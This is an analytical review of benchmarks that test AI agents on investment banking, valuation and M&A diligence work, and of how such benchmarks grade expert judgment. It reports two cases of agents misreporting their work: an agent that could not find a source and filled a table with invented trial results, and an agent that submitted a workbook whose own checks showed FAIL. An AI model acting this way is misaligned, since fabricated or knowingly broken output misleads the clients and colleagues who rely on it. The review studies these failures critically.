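This is $2.1 million more than the all-cash offer. The recommendation doesn't depend much on the 95% and 90% estimates, because Declan's structure is cheaper only if the chance of the later payment is below about 7%. A dealmaker might still ask whether Declan, who wanted up to $53.5 million, would take $50.8 million. That depends on Declan and can't be calculated from the workbook.

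The recommended price depends on the Hale condition, not on EBITDA, so an agent that used 7.180 could still recommend the right price. Its limit of $50.9 million would be just high enough. But if it also overlooked the choice of date, it would think it needed $52.058 million, which is more than its limit. It would then tell the committee that the deal could not work, and Pinecrest could lose the deal.

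The date was the harder point for the models. Hahn and colleagues report that in one acquisition task every attempt by a frontier model missed a saving of $1.25 million from moving the closing date. Several attempts identified the buyer's right to choose the date but did not work out how much it was worth. The amount matches Corliss, where the two prices differ by $1.255 million.

The task's 136 criteria leave little room for a different view. Sustainable EBITDA must be between 7.51 and 7.53, a range that changes equity value by less than $0.2 million, whereas lowering the peer multiple by half a point would reduce it by $3.8 million. One criterion lists a "justifiable alternative" to the recommended price, but it is $1,000 higher and only reflects rounding. Such narrow tolerances are fair if the data room determines the answer, and it largely does. The threshold is in the framework, and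 the mandate includes the right to choose the date. Much of what DeepFinance labels judgment is therefore the ability to find and apply a firm's own rules. That ability is valuable in an analyst, and it is easier to grade than a dispute between two experts with no rule to settle it.

The data room is also small, at less than half a megabyte. It has eleven Word documents of similar length, two spreadsheets, four short emails and a chat export. An agent can read all of it, so the hard part is weighing the documents rather than finding them.

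### Invented companies with planted issues

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, tests the opposite skill. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes the data room of Sentinel Cloud Security, a fictional company that a fictional buyer wants to acquire. Harvey modeled the deal loosely on Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz. The room holds more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), far more than a model can process at once.

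The designers hid dozens of issues in these documents, and the answer key lists the finding and the recommendation for each. Some issues appear in one place, such as a major customer's right to cancel if the company changes owner. Others are gaps, such as missing proof that the company owns or leases certain key offices. The hardest are spread across several documents. For example, Sentinel takes a risky view of copyleft licenses, which can oblige a company to publish software it built on free code, and a reviewer can discover this only by reading the lawyers' memos alongside the technical specifications.

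The new rooms are much more demanding than Harvey's earlier Legal Agent Bench. In one task that Harvey describes in its introduction to that benchmark, a partner tells the agent to review change-of-control clauses in the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company, so the agent already knows what to look for. In Sentinel's room, the agent must decide that for itself.

Pereyra expects agents to struggle because their training rewards them for finding a relevant passage quickly, whereas lawyers in a diligence review read everything. This is plausible, but the announcement contains no scores to support it. First results were due within weeks.

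*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a smaller experiment, measures how a crowded data room affects accuracy and cost. It ran six models twice on 41 questions about an invented finance data room, first giving the agent only the files that contained the answer and then the whole room. This comparison is easy only with invented documents, because whoever wrote them knows where every fact is. With the whole room, accuracy fell for all six models, by 4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a correct answer cost between 1.6 and 7 times as much.

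Some of that fall reflects the test's rules. Claude Fable 5 lost 11.6 points, but on 55% of the questions in the full room it had used up its search allowance and had to answer from what it had already found. The results also suggest that finding the files is only part of the difficulty. With the irrelevant files removed, the models correctly answered every question that linked two facts, but averaged only about 66% on those that linked five, compared with about 57% in the full room. So the number of linked facts affected scores more than the irrelevant files did. However, only seven questions linked five facts, and Sánchez found that some of the study's conclusions depended on the grading program.

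Invented documents can give an exact answer key. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had a program pick the values first and then write each document around them, so nobody had to read the documents to determine the answers. Researchers can also set the difficulty. The auditing study planted errors in 100 sets of documents, five sets for each combination of five error types and four difficulty levels. Researchers can then see whether an agent fails on a type of error or only on its harder versions, which they could rarely do with a collection of real deals.

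Even exact answer keys can be wrong. Sánchez found that two of the 41 questions contradicted their own source documents. In Ahuja's study, one client's figures fell below every legal threshold for professional status, but the key listed them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja's automatic checks all passed, and the error was discovered only because a result looked implausible.

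Large data rooms add another risk. A test set of 3,500 documents is too large to write by hand, and documents written by language models tend to contradict one another unless an outside system keeps the facts consistent, according to *OrgForge* (2026), which describes such a system for company records. Suppose a generated lease gives one rent and a generated budget gives another. An agent that reports this has found a real conflict, but the answer key doesn't include it, so a strict grader would treat it as a false alarm.

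Real documents are messy in ways that people who write invented ones rarely think to copy, such as bad scans, tables that break across pages, and sections that different lawyers drafted years apart. Ahuja therefore treats a tool's accuracy on invented documents as an upper limit on its accuracy on real ones.

### Simulated offices

A junior banker's task usually begins with a message from a senior colleague, who may change their mind before the work is done. Handshake AI, a company that trains AI, has built two tests based on this kind of work.

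Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) drew on 502 current and former investment bankers to produce the 100 tasks in *BankerToolBench*. The agent has a folder of files, a market data service and access to SEC filings, and must deliver what a bank would expect, such as a working spreadsheet and a matching slide deck. It chooses its own method and assumptions. Bankers needed five hours per task on average and 21 hours for the longest. The rubrics average 150 criteria, each weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical).

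GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models in the study, failed nearly half of the criteria. Lau and colleagues also asked bankers how close the work was to something they would send to their boss, and the bankers rated none of it ready to send. On a looser standard, roughly that the work needed only light edits, GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks, and it passed 13% on all three attempts.

Some of the failures came from ignorance of the trade. In one merger model, the agent added $75 million of cost savings to revenue. In another, which scored 22 out of 100, it did all the calculations in a program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet, so they would not have updated if a banker had changed the purchase price.

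The most instructive failure involved a missing document. The agent had to compare several drugs, including one from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals, and cite a source for each figure. It noted that it needed a firmer source for ASLAN's drug, searched for the company's filings and found none. It then filled the table with precise but invented trial results. It should have left the cells blank and explained why. As with the completion date in Corliss, the agent had the information it needed to get this right but did not use it.

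Some criteria concern less important matters. One slide deck lost marks because its main color was Netflix's red instead of the bank's blue. A client would notice, but color schemes and merger arithmetic count toward the same total score, so a reader has to separate them to learn much about judgment.

Lau and colleagues acknowledge that BankerToolBench has no live deal information and no instructions that change midway through a task. Handshake AI's second study, from November 2026, adds changing instructions. According to Toulon in *Frontier AI models are struggling*, each agent plays an analyst at a fictional bank, with a mailbox, a chat program, a calendar and shared files. The agent has to find its assignment among an average of more than 1,300 emails, build the financial model and send it to the right person before a deadline. It also receives corrections while it works, such as an instruction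 to replace 44.50 with 48.00.

Three models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did more than twice as well as any other model on their first attempt. They scored around 70% with partial credit, but Opus 5 completed only about 11% of the tasks to a passable standard. These figures are compatible because a model can get most parts of a task right and still fail the whole. If a task had six essential parts and a model had an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it would get all six right about 12% of the time. Many of the mistakes were small, such as applying 2.5% to the contract price instead of the building cost, or sending the email without the workbook.

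Simulated offices make this kind of mistake easy to grade. The designer sent the correction and so knows that every figure depending on 44.50 had to change. *Bank-World* (2026) applies the same idea to banking operations, where checking only the total balance would miss a payment to the wrong person or a skipped approval. But these checks test whether the agent followed instructions, so it could pass them all with a valuation that no experienced banker would accept.

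### How sure the answer is

A task's author can be sure that a planted issue exists, but how much it matters is still a matter of judgment. Pereyra points out that a change-of-control clause in a million-dollar contract may stop one deal and merely inconvenience another, and that the copyleft issue requires an opinionated reading of copyright law. The seriousness assigned to an issue in the key and the remedy recommended there are the author's opinions, as is the Corliss solution. The author was free to design a company for which those opinions would be obviously right, but real deals are seldom that clear.

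The answer key also covers only the issues its author planted. Suppose a data room contains 40 planted issues and an agent reports 60 issues, 30 of which are on the list. The agent has found 75% of the planted issues, but the other 30 could be false alarms that would waste a week of lawyers' time, sound observations that the author overlooked, or contradictions that a model introduced when it generated the documents. Somebody has to read them to find out. Rooms with no planted issues would also help, since an agent that reports 30 problems in such a room is probably inventing them.

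Disguised deals are a better test of whether an agent can handle a real deal, because nobody designed the conflicts between their documents to be solvable. But somebody still had to decide what the right answer was, and two good analysts might disagree about it. Hahn and colleagues had other experts check that the evidence supported each solution and that the rubric accepted valid alternatives. The solution to the Corliss task is well argued, and most of it follows from the documents, but I would expect a second expert to object to the choice of peers and the treatment of Quarrie.

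For a buyer of such a system, planted issues are therefore best for measuring how much an agent overlooks, and disguised deals are best for seeing how it handles conflicting evidence. Simulated offices show whether it keeps track of instructions. None of the scores can substitute for another, and 57.6% on DeepFinance is not a better result than 51% on Westworld, because the tasks, criteria and models all differ.

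Nearly all the makers have a commercial interest in AI. Halluminate builds training environments for AI companies, and its chief executive told Shao that four of the top five US labs with closed models are paying customers. Individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in it. Handshake AI is also in the training business. Harvey's product already works on live deal documents from the data-room provider Datasite, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Datasite & Harvey link deal documents to AI workflows*. Pereyra presents the invented data rooms partly as a way to train models with customers' feedback. DeepFinance comes from Julius, which sells an AI data analysis tool.

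A company that sells training tasks benefits from showing that today's models fail, and it benefits again when they improve on tasks like its own. Lau and colleagues trained a small open model on just 80 of the BankerToolBench tasks, and its score on the other 20 rose from 1% to 13%. They ask developers not to train on the benchmark, but a lab can buy similar tasks elsewhere. A higher score may then reflect practice at this type of exercise more than better judgment.

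This makes outside checks more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Handshake AI has released the BankerToolBench tasks and code, so anyone can look for the kinds of faults found in the answer keys for public filings. Hahn and colleagues print nine of the 136 criteria for Corliss.

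## Deciding what counts as a correct judgment

A task's designer has to choose what to compare the answers with. For a disputed quantity such as Calder's discount rate, this could be one expert's figure, an expert's rubric, a list of the reasoning steps experts took, the range of values professionals use, or the answers of a panel.

How a benchmark defines a correct judgment can decide whether models look good or bad at judgment. All 24 agents that Lu and colleagues tested on GAUGE passed a smaller share of the judgment criteria than of the mechanical ones. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models, and all six did better on judgment than on facts or calculations. GPT-6 Astra, for example, earned 86.5% of the judgment points and 70.3% of the quantitative ones. *FinAutoRubric*'s judgment criteria accept any well-supported conclusion, whereas many of GAUGE's require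 a particular practice or a value close to a reference value.

### One expert's solution

A single expert's solution is the cheapest answer key, and it sharply separates right answers from wrong ones. It works well when the documents settle the answer, as they mostly did in the Corliss task. To test this kind of key where professionals disagree, Lu and colleagues used 137 valuation workbooks that professionals had built for 65 companies, with two or three built independently for each company. They treated each workbook in turn as the answer key and graded the others for the same company against it.

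They compared up to nine quantities, each with a tolerance. Forecast revenue had to be within 5% of the key, the implied share price within 10%, and the WACC within 50 basis points (half a percentage point). The score was the share of quantities within tolerance. They graded 54 pairs of workbooks in both directions, making 108 comparisons. The median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of scores were below 0.70.

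| Quantity | Within standard tolerance | Within triple tolerance | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% | 90% | 82 |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% | 43 |
| Equity risk premium | 42% | 81% | 86 |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% | 100 |
| Beta | 27% | 67% | 96 |
| Growth after the forecast ends | 27% | 47% | 30 |
| Implied share price | 24% | 53% | 34 |
| WACC | 13% | 56% | 122 |

Analysts agreed most on the risk-free rate, which they can look up, and least on the WACC, which combines several disputed inputs. The median gap between two analysts' WACCs was 147 basis points.

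To see what 147 basis points does to a valuation, take a company that will produce cash of 100 next year, growing by 2% a year for ever. The formula used for Calder's terminal value gives:

First analyst, WACC 8%: 100 ÷ (0.08 − 0.02) = 1,667

Second analyst, WACC 9.47%: 100 ÷ (0.0947 − 0.02) = 1,339

The second valuation is 20% lower, and an ordinary difference in the choice of beta could produce the whole gap. For a company funded only by shares, with an equity risk premium of 6%, raising beta from 1.0 to 1.25 adds 150 basis points to the discount rate.

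If the first analyst's work is the answer key, the second analyst fails on the WACC, because 147 is more than 50, and on the value, because 20% is more than 10%. The second analyst therefore loses two marks for a single difference of opinion, although the two analysts agree on everything else.

Widening the tolerances helps only to a limited extent. At four times the standard tolerances, a third of the comparisons still scored below 0.70, even though the key would count any share price from 60 to 140 as correct when the reference is 100.

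Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes. The workbooks differed in date, purpose and quality, and the comparison cannot show which of two is better. Dates don't seem to be the main cause, because the median was still 0.33 in the 42 comparisons that used the same year's accounts. Lu and colleagues also applied their own tolerances instead of reproducing the full rubrics of other benchmarks, many of which give credit for intermediate steps. Professionals would probably lose fewer marks under the full rubrics.

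### An expert's rubric

With a rubric, graders can give credit for sound steps that lead to a different number, and they can require an answer to address a risk without prescribing its conclusion. Rubrics also make graders more consistent. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 business questions, 74 of them about finance, each with a checklist of five to ten requirements. Two experts graded every answer, and their marks correlated at 0.52 on the checklist but only 0.29 on general qualities such as reasoning and communication.

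Graders can agree that an answer misses a requirement even when the requirement isn't a good one. In one EuroExec question, the head of a German grocery chain must choose between three expansion plans and wants a one-page memo for the board. Two experts who graded the same model's memo nearly agreed on its checklist score, giving it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8, but one rated its practicality 5 out of 5 and the other rated it 2.

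The checklist required the memo to discuss the political risk of job cuts, break down investment by component for each of five years, and compare labor costs with and without entering Italy. The question asked for none of this. One good adviser might include some of it, while another might leave it out of a one-page memo. The low mark shows that the model did not anticipate what the question's author wanted, which is weaker evidence of bad judgment.

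The way the experts wrote the questions may have encouraged such requirements. They had to revise each question or its checklist until a test model met no more than 60% of the requirements, which took about 30 attempts on average. They could reach that threshold by making the problem harder or by adding requirements that nobody could guess.

For 33 questions, the authors wrote their own ideal answers, and other experts graded these without knowing who had written them. The authors' answers met 94.9% of the checklist requirements, against 54.8% for Claude Fable 5, the best model. The gap in general quality was much smaller, at 4.33 against 4.04 out of 5. The authors had also written the checklists, so they knew what to include. But graders still ranked the author's answer first 74% of the time, so knowing the checklist probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

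Lee and colleagues point out that institutions also differ on what counts as evidence or as a material risk, so a public benchmark cannot satisfy all their standards. In their method, experts write general guidance once, and language models then research and check a rubric for each question.

A useful way to grade disputed answers is to list an accepted value for each legitimate convention. A model may follow any one convention but may not mix them. For the Dayforce question in BigFinanceBench, such a rubric could accept $320.4 million if the model deducts the year's software spending, or $339.8 million if it reverses only the amortization.

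Three analysts compared these generated rubrics with expert ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. Each analyst preferred the generated rubrics overall. The analysts worked for LinqAlpha, the company behind the method, so an outside panel would be more convincing. They also disagreed about what a good rubric contains. Some disliked scoring every intermediate step, while another preferred it.

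### The reasoning that experts used

A rubric's author usually lists what a good answer should contain. In *Hedge-Bench*, Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to record what experts actually think about. Their company, Trata, connects two hedge fund analysts by phone to discuss anonymously a company they both know. The researchers turned recordings of these calls into 102 tasks. Each task gives the agent an open-ended topic to reason about and a folder of documents dated no later than the call.

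The answer key has three or four themes, each divided into "moves", the specific points that an answer should make. In a task about the satellite company Iridium, one theme is that Iridium's radio band works where others fail. The moves under this theme are that the band's signals get through storms and foliage, that it is more reliable than broadband for critical messages, and that it suits moving vehicles.

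For a theme with n moves, an answer must make at least max(1, min(n − 1, 3)) of them, which means two out of three or three out of five. A move earns nothing if it rests on an invented fact. An answer gets 4 points if it covers every theme and reconciles conflicting evidence, 3 if it covers every theme without reconciling the evidence, and at most 2 if it covers only some of the themes.

The best of the eight models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 1.92 points and got a perfect score in just over 15% of attempts. That rate is low partly because the scoring is so strict that a model can raise more than half of the analysts' themes and still fail most tasks. Sonnet covered 56.4% of the themes. If it had that chance of covering each theme independently, it would cover all of them 18% of the time on a task with three themes and 10% of the time on a task with four.

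According to Cho and colleagues, outside reviews indicated that the analysts largely agreed on which questions mattered for each company and disagreed mostly about the answers. If that holds generally, a list of questions worth asking is easier to defend as a grading standard than a list of conclusions. Grading on questions also gives no credit for a lucky guess.

However, an answer that matches what two analysts said may not show good judgment, because both analysts may have overlooked the same problem. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that another pair could have produced a different rubric, but they didn't have a second pair discuss the same companies to see how much the rubrics would differ.

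Better reasoning can also earn no points. In another Iridium task, a Claude model linked the physics of the radio band to Iridium's exclusive rights to use it, and argued that together these would keep competitors out for 10 to 15 years. Human reviewers judged insights of this kind new and worth considering, but these insights earned no points. Cho and colleagues say they do not penalize arguments outside the rubric, but an agent that develops an original argument and skips an expected theme scores lower than one that covers the expected themes.

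The rubrics may not match the conversations. A language model wrote each rubric in a single pass, and the main check was whether the documents support a move, not whether either analyst had made it.

Cho and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to decide whether an answer makes each move and whether its facts are invented. They call their grading "deterministic" and criticize other benchmarks for relying on model judges, but only the arithmetic that follows the model's decisions is deterministic. They set the model to vary as little as possible between runs, which makes its decisions more repeatable but not more accurate.

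*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can reproduce the documented methods of well-known investors. For example, Warren Buffett has said that he doesn't understand drug companies well enough to invest in them. A model applying his method should therefore reject a drug company at the first step, however attractive its accounts. The answers can be checked, but the test measures faithfulness to a method. As Chen and Qu acknowledge, a model that made money in some other way would get no credit.

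Such a test is useful for a firm that wants its own procedure followed, as Pinecrest did with its 80% threshold, but the firm should also check each step separately. In a preliminary run, fluent writing hid missing steps. Claude scored 0.93 on an overall measure for questions about these procedures, while the leading models reconstructed the individual steps with an accuracy of only about 0.77.

### A range of professional practice

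GAUGE accepts a range of values for some disputed quantities. Lu and colleagues licensed 1,001 valuation workbooks that analysts had built for commercial work on 922 companies. They used the workbooks to create 196 tasks and measure which values professionals use.

A submission is scored on up to 56 criteria. Code checks 29 of them, such as whether the cash flow statement matches the balance sheet. A model judge marks 23, such as whether the memo ties each risk to an assumption in the workbook. The other four are numerical rules for the WACC, profit margins, business segment margins, and implied price multiples. Criteria that don't suit a company are left out, so a submission about a bank isn't marked on WACC. Each criterion is scored 0, 1 or 2, which convert to 0, 60 and 100 points, but those checked by code can receive only 0 or 60 points.

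The range for the weighted average cost of capital (WACC) has two parts. One extends 374 basis points either side of the WACC in a professional's workbook for the same company, because nine in ten pairs of analysts differed by no more than that. The other runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of WACCs in the company's industry. A value inside both gets full marks. A value outside gets partial credit if it misses by no more than half the range's width.

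In the example above, the first analyst's 8% gives a range of 4.26% to 11.74%. If the industry range is 7% to 10.5%, any answer within that industry range gets full marks, including the second analyst's 9.47%. Answers outside it but between 5.25% and 12.25% get partial credit.

| Grading rule | Accepted WACC | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 basis points of the first analyst | 7.5% to 8.5% | 1,538 to 1,818 |
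| GAUGE, full marks | 7% to 10.5% | 1,176 to 2,000 |
| GAUGE, at least partial credit | 5.25% to 12.25% | 976 to 3,077 |
| The 374-point range without the industry limit | 4.26% to 11.74% | 1,027 to 4,425 |

The second analyst no longer loses marks under the range, but the range is wide. Two analysts could both get full marks for the WACC even if one's valuation were 70% higher than the other's. Without the industry limit, the highest valuation would be more than four times the lowest.

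### Limits on the score of a broken model

Averaging can hide a fatal mistake, so Lu and colleagues cap the total score when code finds any of eight structural failures. If it finds more than one, the lowest cap applies.

| Failure | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| A forecast uses data from a later period | 35 |
| The balance sheet doesn't balance | 40 |
| The cash flow statement and balance sheet show different cash | 45 |
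| Too many forecasts are typed-in numbers | 50 |
| A cited source cell doesn't exist or is empty | 50 |
| Segments don't add up to the company total | 55 |
| A circular formula is unresolved | 60 |
| The step from company value to share value is missing or wrong | 60 |

One agent's model of Verizon passed 24 of the 25 criteria in its stored scorecard. It failed only the check that the balance sheet balances, and the gap reached $96 billion by 2030. The agent had built a page of checks that showed "FAIL" for all five forecast years, but it submitted the workbook anyway. A cap lowered its average from 69.6 points to 40. The cap seems right, because a senior colleague would surely have sent the workbook back.

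Other caps depend partly on format. Brokers' real research models triggered several of these caps because the files had broken data links or combined tables that the code could not read. Lu and colleagues kept the caps and instead tested the code on workbooks in the required format. The cap for using later data caught 17 of 1,011 agent workbooks, all because a formula read a later period of the forecast. It would not detect an agent that relied on memorized knowledge of what later happened to the company.

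### What the agents could and couldn't do

All 24 agents attempted the same 48 tasks. Claude Fable 5 came first with 53.4 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 49.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46.5. The median agent's pass rate was 26 percentage points lower on judgment criteria than on mechanical ones.

The agents knew the standard methods but seldom adapted them to the company. They defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of cases, but separated the spending that keeps a business running from the spending that expands it in only 2%, and tested how the valuation responds to operating assumptions such as sales volumes in only 9%. The best agent's valuation of the manufacturer Emerson tested only changes in the WACC and long-run growth, and the AI judge gave it zero on this last criterion in all five votes. According to Lu and colleagues, though, the instructions had included those two variables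 as an example, so some of these failures may come from following instructions.

The label "judgment" is also broader than it sounds. At least ten of the criteria in that group are code checks, and three of those only test whether the agent copied the historical accounts correctly. The 26-point gap therefore doesn't isolate how agents handle disputed questions.

The agents' discount rates were coarse, and 40% of their WACC estimates were exact multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in a sample of professional workbooks. But when ranking companies by risk, the agents agreed with a professional (correlations of 0.36 to 0.42) about as much as two professionals agreed with each other (0.38).

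### What a range rewards

A practice range shows what professionals do, which can differ from what they should do. Suppose everyone who values the example company assumes it will grow 3% to 4% a year forever, in an economy that will grow by only 2.5%. A range built from their workbooks would include their shared mistake and exclude the 2% used by a more careful analyst.

Accepting any answer within a range also rewards a system for knowing the usual values. An agent that always gave the median WACC for the company's industry would usually pass the WACC criterion without having studied the company. When Lu and colleagues gave an agent tables of typical assumptions for each industry, with no company figures, its score for valuation judgment rose by 4.0 points. They also trained a model on 146 successful attempts at other tasks. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, but its score for assumptions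 fell by 4.9 and its total score hardly changed. They conclude that agents learn from such data which numbers professionals typically use, but not the judgment behind them.

To test whether the industry ranges could exclude bad values, Lu and colleagues took real WACCs from companies they had left out when building the ranges, and then shifted them. The ranges included 82% of the real values and excluded 58% of those shifted by 294 basis points, twice the typical gap between analysts. In the example, raising the WACC from 8% by that much would cut the valuation by a third, to 1,119.

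GAUGE also depends on single analysts more than the title *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* suggests. Its margin rule compares the agent's forecast with the one in a single hidden workbook, and gives full marks only within 1.5 percentage points or 8%. Its range for price multiples extends 20% either side of one analyst's figures, but the median gap between two professionals' share prices was 25%, so many professionals would probably miss full marks on multiples.

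GAUGE's four numerical rules hardly affect its ranking of agents. Code could apply the WACC rule to 801 of the 1,011 completed workbooks, the multiples rule to 364, the margin rule to 270 and the segment rule to nine. Removing all four rules gave a rank correlation of 0.965 with the original ranking, while removing the 23 criteria marked by the model judge gave 0.683. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how well the model judge applies a rubric, much as in the benchmarks GAUGE criticizes.

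The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the consensus of three experts on 86.7% of 460 cases, while the experts agreed with each other on 89.4%. Agreement was lowest on valuation, at 82.9%. A judge from a rival developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96 of the workbooks about five points lower on the judged criteria but also ranked Claude Fable 5 first. These checks support the judge's use of the rubric, but they can't show that the rubric describes good judgment, because the experts and both judges worked from it.

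### The human scores don't fit the published rules

Lu and colleagues also had 55 people attempt three tasks each, with the same materials as the agents but more time. With unfinished work scored as zero, senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The lowest-scoring senior analyst did better than the highest-scoring junior analyst. The test seems to measure real expertise, since scores rose so clearly with experience, but the participants came from the same commercial network that supplied the workbooks and may share its conventions.

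Fable 5 scores 53.4 on this scale, below 15 of the 18 juniors. But the details are hard to reconcile with that ranking. The table counts only completed work.

| Group | Mechanical criteria passed | Judgment criteria passed | Average of the two | Attempts capped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 92.5% | 88.9% | 90.7 | 17% | 88.3 |
| 18 junior analysts | 85.8% | 59.1% | 72.5 | 55% | 69.9 |
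| 25 students | 65.7% | 45.2% | 55.5 | 74% | 53.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 78% | 85.5 | 10% | 53.4 |

The juniors scored 16.5 points higher than Fable 5, even though they passed fewer criteria of both kinds and triggered a cap more than five times as often. This may be because a criterion counts as passed with a mark of either 1 or 2, so the juniors could have passed fewer criteria but earned 2s more often.

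The arithmetic rules this out as a full explanation. A cap limits an attempt to 60 points at most, and 55% of the juniors' completed attempts were capped. For all of them to average 69.9, the rest must have averaged at least:

(69.9 − 0.55 × 60) ÷ 0.45 = 82

The seniors' average score of 88.3 seems to be higher than GAUGE's published rules allow, even though 17% of their attempts triggered a cap. Code checks can earn only 60 points each, so even a perfect workbook falls well short of 100. GAUGE averages five groups of criteria. If every criterion applies, the highest possible group scores are about 70, 69, 97, 85 and 73, which gives a maximum overall score of about 79. Leaving out criteria that don't apply changes this maximum by only a few points.

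The human scores follow a different pattern. Each group's score is about 2.4 points below the average of its two pass rates, as if a pass earned 100 points instead of 60 and the caps hardly mattered. Fable 5's score is 32 points below the average of its two pass rates. If Fable 5 followed the human pattern, it would score about 83, well above the juniors and just below the lowest-scoring senior, who scored 83.8.

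This suggests that Lu and colleagues scored people and agents on different scales, but it is an inference from published averages. They state that both went through the same scoring system. One example in their appendices describes a code check that could have earned a 2, so they may have used more than one version of the rules. They attribute the agent's low rate of caps to its precise formatting, but they don't explain its low score. Until somebody recalculates the human results from the original marks, the claim that the best agent is worse than most junior analysts is unreliable. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between agents.

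### A panel's answers

A designer could also have several experts answer the same question independently and use the spread of their answers as the answer key. If they all get the same documents and as-of date, their disagreements can't come from different information, which may cause some of the differences between GAUGE's workbooks. The spread also shows which questions are disputed. If nine out of ten experts choose a WACC between 8% and 8.5%, an answer of 11% needs a good explanation.

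The main problem is the amount of expert time required. If a panel of n experts and one further expert are drawn from the same population, the chance that the further expert's answer lies between the panel's lowest and highest is (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1). With three experts on the panel, that chance is only 50%, so the key would reject the answers of half of equally qualified experts. Reaching 90% takes a panel of 19. Lu and colleagues cite eight to ten hours for a discounted cash flow model, so 19 experts would need at least 150 hours in total to value one company.

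Asking one expert for a range is cheaper but unreliable. Many of the professional workbooks contained several valuations of the same company, based on different methods or assumptions. Lu and colleagues took the lowest and highest of these values as a range and found that it contained another analyst's share price only 54% of the time.

The middle of a panel's valuations isn't always a good answer. In the Dell case, one forecast assumed the company would achieve 25% of its planned savings and another assumed 75%. If half the panel used each forecast, their valuations would form two clusters, and a value between them might match nobody's view of the company. The designer could accept each cluster as a separate answer, as Lee and colleagues do with conventions, and require the model to justify its choice.

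Panel members can also share a mistake, especially if they trained at the same firms or read the same research. Recruiting some members from lenders and short sellers, who look for reasons a company will fail, would help. To save money, the designer could ask the panel only for the few inputs that affect the valuation most, such as the WACC and long-run growth, and use code to calculate the rest.

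## Grading open-ended work with experts and model judges

Even with an answer key, someone has to decide whether a memo estimates the sales at stake or only mentions them, and two careful readers may disagree. Experts are too slow and expensive to mark every answer in a large test, so most benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Its marks are useful only if they closely match those of experts who are themselves reliable.

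### From criteria to a score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical method. The researchers' company, Scale AI, had professionals write 600 finance tasks with 10,264 criteria. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer. It has a weight from −10 to 10, which is negative if the statement describes something a good answer should not contain. A model judge checks each criterion separately, and the score is the total weight of the true statements divided by the total of all the positive weights.

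A rubric of this kind for the Calder memo might look like this:

| Statement about the memo | Weight | True of this memo? |
|---|---|---|
| It says the water utility can cancel if Calder changes owner | 10 | Yes |
| It estimates the sales at stake | 7 | Yes |
| It proposes a protection, such as getting consent before closing | 6 | No |
| It gives the length of the contract | 2 | Yes |
| It says the utility has already consented, which is false | −8 | Yes |

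The memo scores (10 + 7 + 2 − 8) ÷ 25, or 44%. If the false statement had a weight of −4 instead of −8, the memo would score 60%. The weights are therefore judgments too, and an expert who agrees with every criterion may still object to the total.

Graders often run a model judge several times and take the majority vote. If the judge has an 80% chance of marking a criterion correctly and its errors are independent, taking the majority of five votes raises that chance to 94%. But if the judge misreads a cancellation clause the same way every time, the majority vote will be wrong too.

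### Agreement beyond chance

The usual test of a judge is how often it agrees with experts, but a simple percentage can mislead. Suppose two graders each pass 19 of 20 memos and fail a different one. They agree on 90% of the memos, yet two people who failed one memo in 20 at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

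A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two graders above score −0.05.

Many rubrics use an ordered scale, on which confusing a 4 with a 5 matters less than confusing a 1 with a 5. Weighted kappa takes this into account. The usual version squares the distance between two marks, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed squared differences ÷ squared differences expected by chance)

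Suppose an expert and a model judge both mark 20 memos from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong).

| | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert gives 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Expert gives 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Expert gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |

They agree exactly on 14 memos and differ by one point on six, so the observed squared differences add up to 6. The number expected by chance in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 20. For example, chance alone would produce 6 × 7 ÷ 20 = 2.1 memos that the expert marks 1 and the judge marks 3. Over the whole table, chance would produce 9.6 memos with a one-point difference and 3.6 with a two-point difference:

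9.6 × 1 + 3.6 × 4 = 24

weighted κ = 1 − 6 ÷ 24 = 0.75

Unweighted kappa would be 0.55. If the judge had given a 1 instead of a 2 to the bottom-row memo it undermarked, exact agreement would still be 70%, but weighted kappa would fall to 0.64.

PRBench's marks are yes or no, so Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement with unweighted kappa. Two experts and three model judges marked answers to 101 tasks. Kappa between the two experts was 0.59. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. By this measure, a cheap judge from 2025 could already stand in for one expert. But the experts agreed only moderately, even though the rubric writers had instructions to write objective criteria.

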